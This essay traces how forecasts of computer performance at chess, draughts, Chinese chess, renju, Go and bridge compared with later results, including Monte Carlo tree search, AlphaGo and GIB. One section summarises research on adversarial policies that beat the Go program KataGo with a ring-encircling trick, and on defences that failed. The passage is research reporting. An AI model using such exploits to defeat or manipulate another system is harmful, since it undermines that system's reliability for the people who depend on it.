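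Kasparov asked for a return match of ten games, but IBM retired the machine. The best evidence in 2000 therefore came from weaker commercial programs such as Deep Junior, which scored 4.5 out of 9 against grandmasters at Dortmund that summer. Another, Deep Fritz, drew an eight-game match in 2002 with Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title. A later version beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. Allis's forecast of World Champion level by 2000 was therefore about right, though nobody had shown it by his own test, and programs took several more years to become clearly superior.

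### What others predicted for chess

People had been forecasting this event for decades. A panel of experts at a 1984 conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top human, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recalled that when a reporter asked Kasparov in January 1988 whether a computer could beat even a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in tournament play later in 1988.

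Its success made some people too optimistic. Keene (1989) reported in *Computer slayer* that Hans Berliner expected computers to outplay the champion within four years. COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) included a similar forecast from Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery.

The broadest sample of opinion comes from the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, where 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program could beat the world champion. In the newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, Phelps and Whitley (1993) relayed the answers from a book by David Levy and Monty Newborn. The question didn't specify whether this meant a match or a single game, but Robert Hyatt, who had taken part, understood it to mean a match for the title.

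| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When a program would beat the champion |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Jaap van den Herik | Before 2000 |
| 1986 | David Levy, extending the trend in programs' ratings | 1994 |
| Reported in 1989 | Hans Berliner | By 1993 |
| 1989 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1994 |
| 1989 | Edmonton survey | Median about 2000, mean 2005 |
| 1989 | David Levy | 2014 |
| 1989 | David Cahlander | Never |
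| Reported in 1990 | Jim Adams | By 1994 |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt | 2010–2020 |

The 1990 forecast that Allis later reprinted, that chess programs would reach World Champion level by 2000, was close to the middle of expert opinion. The median answer in Edmonton was also 2000, three years after Deep Blue actually beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building the machine, predicted 1994.

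Levy's 1986 prediction, which he extrapolated from ratings from 1967 to 1985, missed by three years. His 1989 estimate, which relied on his own judgement, missed by 17 years. In December 1989, he lost all four games of a match to Deep Thought. *ComputerChess History* recounts that he had spent twenty years challenging programmers to beat him.

Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, had predicted the year 2000 in Edmonton but grew more pessimistic as he worked on the problem. He gave the example of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) with no friendly pawns beside it to support it. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and sometimes ties up the pieces that have to defend it. A strong human can usually tell which, but a program couldn't search far enough to find out, and a general rule about passed pawns would often mislead it. Cray Blitz had recently created such a pawn in a good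 position and was lucky to escape with a draw.

Allis's caution about chess in 1994 rested on much the same argument. Both men had identified a real weakness, but Deep Blue needed only enough knowledge, combined with a very deep search, to make fewer serious mistakes than its opponent over six games. It could do that without a grandmaster's understanding of every such position.

### Draughts, Chinese chess and professional renju

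The strongest draughts program in 1994 was Stef Keetman's Truus, which ranked around 40th in the world. It did better at fast play, where it had beaten the reigning champion, Alexei Chizhov, in one game and finished ninth in a tournament that included almost all the strong human players. Truus searched about 10 ply ahead and used around 1,000 tactical patterns that it had learned by generalising automatically. Keetman credited these patterns for its unbeaten record against other programs since 1990. Its positional knowledge, which he had coded by hand, was still its main weakness against experts.

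It is unclear whether draughts programs had drawn level with the best humans by 2000. The 2002 survey by van den Herik and colleagues still forecast Over Champion level only for 2010, which also seems to have been too early. In 2012 the former world champion Alexander Schwarzman beat the program Maximus in a six-game match, with one win and five draws. Strong players draw so many games that a short match reveals little about small differences in strength, but this one didn't show that the program was superior.

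Allis expected Chinese chess programs to trail Western chess programs by several years. Grand Master level was a modest target if it meant only being able to beat most human players, and programs had probably reached it by 2000, though they had not beaten the best players. In the ICGA Journal (2004), Shi-Jim Yen and three colleagues predicted that a program would defeat a top human player before 2010, based on twenty years of improvement.

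In August 2006 a program running on a supercomputer made by the Chinese company Inspur beat a team of five grandmasters at Chinese chess by 11 points to 9. It then drew both its games against Xu Yinchuan, one of the strongest players in the world. The win over the grandmasters came nine years after Deep Blue's victory, so Allis was right about the delay.

Professional renju was the least plausible entry in the Over Champion category. In 1994 the best programs, such as Vertex, played at 2 or 3 kyu, the level of an intermediate to strong club player. Vertex looked 16 ply ahead but considered only the 14 most promising moves in each position, and it relied on patterns and openings supplied by a correspondence champion. Allis saw no fundamental obstacle, because the threat searches used to solve go-moku might also help find good positional moves in renju. Even so, he lowered his expectation for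 2000 to Grand Master level. It is uncertain how close programs came to that level, but there is no sign that any had overtaken the best professionals by 2000.

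## Go and bridge, where humans were expected to stay ahead

In 1994 Allis expected humans to remain superior at Go and bridge for at least ten years, "if not for much longer". He gave no date by which a program might beat the champion at either game.

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to enclose more territory than the opponent. As amateurs improve, their ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. Each rank is worth about one handicap stone, a free stone that the weaker player places before the game, so an 8-kyu player needs about eight stones for an even chance against a 1-dan player. Professionals have their own dan scale, with smaller steps.

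The best programs of 1994, Mark Boon's Goliath and Ken Chen's Go Intellect, played at 8 to 10 kyu, the level of weak club players. Allis did not expect any program to reach even 1 dan by 2000. He didn't attribute their weakness to a lack of effort. Boon and Chen were both 5-dan players, and according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered more than a million US dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. Its sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament with the prize unclaimed.

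### The experience obstacle

Allis's explanation for the weakness of Go programs runs as follows:

1. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn. Looking just four ply ahead produces 3.9 billion sequences, about 2,600 times as many as in chess.
2. Strong humans consider only a few of these moves, because they have learned which patterns of stones make "good shape" or "bad shape". They use patterns in the same way to judge whether a group of stones will survive.
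3. In checkers, and less completely in chess, a program can make up for missing patterns by searching deeply. In Go it can't.
4. A Go program therefore needs either pattern knowledge like that of human experts or some other way to compensate.

Allis thought a novice could learn enough in a few hundred games to beat the best program in the world. Programs gained nothing comparable from playing. He recommended Go and bridge for studying this problem because they separate it from the need for common sense that complicates most of artificial intelligence.

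The mathematician I. J. Good had described a similar choice for programmers in 1965, in a passage that the British Go Association quotes. They could formalise the principles of good strategy, which he found "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess", or design a program that learns.

The third step was the most open to doubt because it generalised from the search methods of the time. TD-Gammon had already learned the patterns of backgammon, but nobody had shown that the same approach would work in Go.

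### Go programs in 2000

No program came near a dan rating by 2000. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, played three trainee professionals who each gave it an 11-stone handicap, and it won two of the games. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats the trainees as 6-dan amateurs, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu.

Even that was generous if the opponent knew the programs' weaknesses. Martin Müller, who wrote the 2023 survey of solved games, is a 6-dan amateur. In August 1998 he gave the program The Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and won by six points, as he describes in *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (2001). On the usual scale, a player who needs more than 29 stones against a 6 dan is weaker than 24 kyu, not far above a beginner. The program won the Ing Cup, the main computer tournament, a few months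 later. Müller thought its main mistake against him was to fight a stronger player on even terms when it could have protected its huge lead with slow, safe moves.

Programs looked better when they played each other. In *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000*, Müller found few really big mistakes in the deciding game of a London tournament in August 2000. But both programs mostly surrounded territory and avoided fights, which hid much of the game's difficulty. In 2002 the ICGA Journal rated the strongest programs at "an intermediate amateur level".

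According to computer-go.info, between about 2000 and 2006 chess programs could use extra processing power to search deeper, but Go programs could make little use of it. One would expect this from Allis's third step. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001) concluded that the standard methods behind Deep Blue, Chinook and Logistello were useful in Go but were not enough to produce a strong program.

### Monte Carlo tree search

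A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go, one player's lead in territory may be worth less than the other's stronger position, and nobody had found a formula that weighed the two well. Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers introduced in 2006, needs no such formula. The program plays partly random games from the current position to the end, where the score is easy to count, and favors the moves that win most often.

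A review by Sylvain Gelly and colleagues, *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012), divides each simulated game into four phases:

1. **Descent:** the program follows the most promising moves through the positions it has already stored.
2. **Roll-out:** when it runs out of stored positions, it plays both sides semi-randomly until the game ends.
3. **Update:** it adds the result to the record of every move it chose during the descent.
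4. **Growth:** it stores the first new position it reached.

It is hard to tell which moves are promising after only a few trials, because a move may have a poor record through bad luck. One widely used rule scores each move as W/n + C√(ln N / n), where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, W is the number of those games it won, N is the number of simulations from that position, and C is a constant. The second term gives a bonus to moves with few trials.

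Suppose C is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. Move A won 48 of 80, or 60%, and move B won 10 of 20, or 50%. The bonus is 0.24 for A and 0.48 for B, so their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, and the program tries B next. If B keeps losing, its average and bonus both fall and the program goes back to A. With a large enough C and unlimited time, this rule finds the best move. In practice that could take far too long, but the program gets useful answers much sooner, and more processors improve them.

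Programs improved quickly, as the table shows. Most of its entries from 2008 to 2016 come from the British Go Association.

| Year | Program | Result on the full board |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Goliath, Go Intellect | 8–10 kyu |
| 1997 | Handtalk | About 6 kyu |
| 2008 | MoGo | Beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap |
| 2010 | Zen | Reached 3 dan on the KGS Go server |
| 2012 | Zen | Beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with four stones |
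| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Lost a match without handicap to a 6-dan amateur, but won a game |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo | Beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 |

When programs reached dan level depends on the rating system. MoGo's professional opponent put it at 2 or 3 dan in 2008, while Hsu rates programs at 1 to 4 kyu that year and at 1 dan in 2010. John Tromp, who was about 1 dan, beat The Many Faces of Go in a $1,000 challenge match at the end of 2010 but lost a rerun against Zen in early 2012.

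This climb counts against a strong version of Allis's diagnosis, that a program would have to learn from experience before it could play well. Gelly and colleagues stressed that their programs started with minimal knowledge of Go. The programs did learn something from their simulated games, but only about the current position. Search could make up for missing patterns once programmers had changed how it evaluated positions. Allis had allowed for this in his fourth step, though he gave no sign of expecting it.

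The evidence is somewhat mixed, because the strongest programs before AlphaGo also used statistics learned from expert games to choose which moves to examine. Simple Monte Carlo methods had reached only weak amateur level, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, and the programs that added expert statistics were still below professional level. In a lecture dated 22 October 2015, Hsu told students that computer Go had had no major breakthrough since 2012. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui less than two weeks earlier, but Google DeepMind didn't announce the result until January.

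### AlphaGo

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks, which Silver and colleagues trained in stages on millions of positions. They took their figures for the size of Go from Allis's thesis.

AlphaGo's developers began with a policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move. They trained it to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games on the KGS server. On positions it had not seen before, it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

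A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat moves from games it lost. The trained copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move, although the network did no searching.

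In the last stage, the team trained a value network to estimate who will win from a given position. They first used complete human games, but successive positions in a game are almost identical and share one result, so the network memorised results and did badly on new games. They solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself.

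During a game, the policy network directed the search towards plausible moves. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast roll-out. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often. Against Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

The policy network is strong evidence for Allis's view. It narrowed the choice of moves much as he had said humans do, and its wins over Pachi show that learned patterns alone could produce strong amateur play.

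AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, which answered the possible objection that AlphaGo had only copied human experience. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started the program with random play. A single network proposed moves and estimated who would win. The program played against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations in each position, which usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

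After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training it rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually played some new ones more often. A similar network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves but lost to the self-taught one. Programs therefore needed some kind of pattern knowledge, but it didn't have to come from human experts.

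AlphaGo Zero also complicates Allis's division between patterns and search. A larger version, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network alone was therefore almost as strong as the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144. Allis had treated search mainly as a substitute for experience, but AlphaGo Zero's network had also learned its patterns from the results of earlier searches.

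The program learned far less from each game than a person does. After three hours of training, it still focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By then it had played about 200,000 games, assuming a steady rate, while Allis's novice needed only a few hundred to overtake the best programs of 1994.

### Other forecasts for Go

David Levy had been predicting that a program would reach World Champion level at Go in about 2035. He admitted his mistake in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, a month before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. His reasoning was close to Allis's. Go has an enormous number of possible moves, and strong players talk about "better shape" without being able to explain it. Levy concluded that programmers could not get this knowledge from experts, so progress would be slow. But AlphaGo's programmers didn't need such explanations, because the network could learn from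 the experts' moves.

Levy's prediction was off by about 18 years, though he had earlier predicted correctly that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994.

In their 2002 survey, van den Herik and colleagues forecast that in 2010 Go programs would be at World Champion level on the 9×9 board but still amateurs on the full board. They were still amateurs on the full board, but that category was broad enough to include both 6 kyu and 3 dan. On the 9×9 board, Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, identify MoGo as the first program to reach dan level. A version of MoGo beat a top professional on that board without a handicap in July 2010, but a single game can't establish that it played at World Champion level.

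Experts remained cautious about computer Go almost until the victory over Fan Hui. When Silver and colleagues announced it, they wrote that people had thought such a result was at least a decade away.

### How to beat a superhuman program

Lee Sedol's one win against AlphaGo came after an unexpected 78th move, a wedge between two of AlphaGo's stones. The program played so badly afterwards that its developers spent the next day looking for the cause, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025).

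Wang, Gleave and colleagues later found a much more reliable weakness in KataGo, a superhuman program that anyone can download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), they trained other programs specifically to defeat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against it, although they didn't play Go well in general. In the most effective attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack also worked against other strong programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

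Attempts to fix the problem have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeatedly training the program against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new forms of the same trick.

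Müller's 29-stone victory also depended on knowing how a program went wrong, but that program was much weaker than KataGo. In Allis's terms, Go programs seem to have progressed more in learning patterns than in applying them flexibly. KataGo has learned from a vast number of games how to judge whether stones are safe, yet it still misapplies that knowledge to a shape that a competent amateur can read correctly.

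### Bridge

Bridge has four players in two partnerships. They first bid to set a contract, which specifies how many tricks one side must win and which suit, if any, will be trumps. A bid also gives the other players information about the bidder's hand. One member of the side that wins the bidding, the declarer, then plays both their own cards and their partner's hand, which lies face up on the table.

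Allis predicted in his table that bridge programs would reach Grand Master level by 2000, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in the same chapter. He described the best programs of 1994 as amateurs at most and said that the experience obstacle blocked further progress. This is not strictly a contradiction, since a Grand Master program could still be weaker than the best humans. But he gave no reason to think that programs would improve from amateur to Grand Master level in six years. The most likely explanation is that he kept a guess from 1990 that he no longer believed, and his wish for a lower "Master" category also suggests this.

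He thought the main difficulty was vague information. Programmers had to list the kinds of hand that each bid might describe, and their programs struggled when opponents used a different bidding system. The programs also made poor use of information from the bidding when playing the cards. Human beginners have the same trouble but overcome it with practice. Levy had been far more optimistic in 1989, when he predicted that existing technology could produce a world-champion-level bridge program by brute-force search.

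The program GIB, written by the American computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, soon showed how much search could achieve in bridge. It generated many random deals of the hidden cards that fitted the bidding and the play so far. It worked out the best play for each deal as if all the cards were visible, and chose the card that did best on average. This method undervalues plays meant to discover where the cards are, because their location is already known in each simulated deal.

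GIB won the world computer championship in 1998. The same year it came twelfth against 34 leading human players in a contest of card-play problems, a remarkable result by the standards of 1994, but the contest tested only declarer play. In 1999 Zia Mahmood, one of the world's best-known players, beat GIB and several other programs. By 2000 GIB could probably beat most human players, which would satisfy Hsu's loose definition of Grand Master, but it did not match the experts at the whole game.

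Later programs came closer. The program Jack played 196 deals, including the bidding, against seven leading Dutch pairs in matches that a Dutch magazine reported in 2005 and 2006. It beat three of the pairs but lost overall by 385 points to 359. Humans had kept a narrow lead for the decade that Allis predicted.

In March 2022 the French company NukkAI matched its program NooK against eight world champions in Paris. The champions and NooK played the same 800 deals, in 80 sets of ten, and NooK had the better score in 67 sets. They didn't play against each other but as declarer against the same computer opponents, which were weaker than expert humans, and they neither bid nor defended. The match therefore left out most of the communication between partners, where Allis had thought programs weakest, and did not show how NooK would fare against human defenders.

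It is unclear whether any program had overtaken the best human partnerships at the full game by late 2026.
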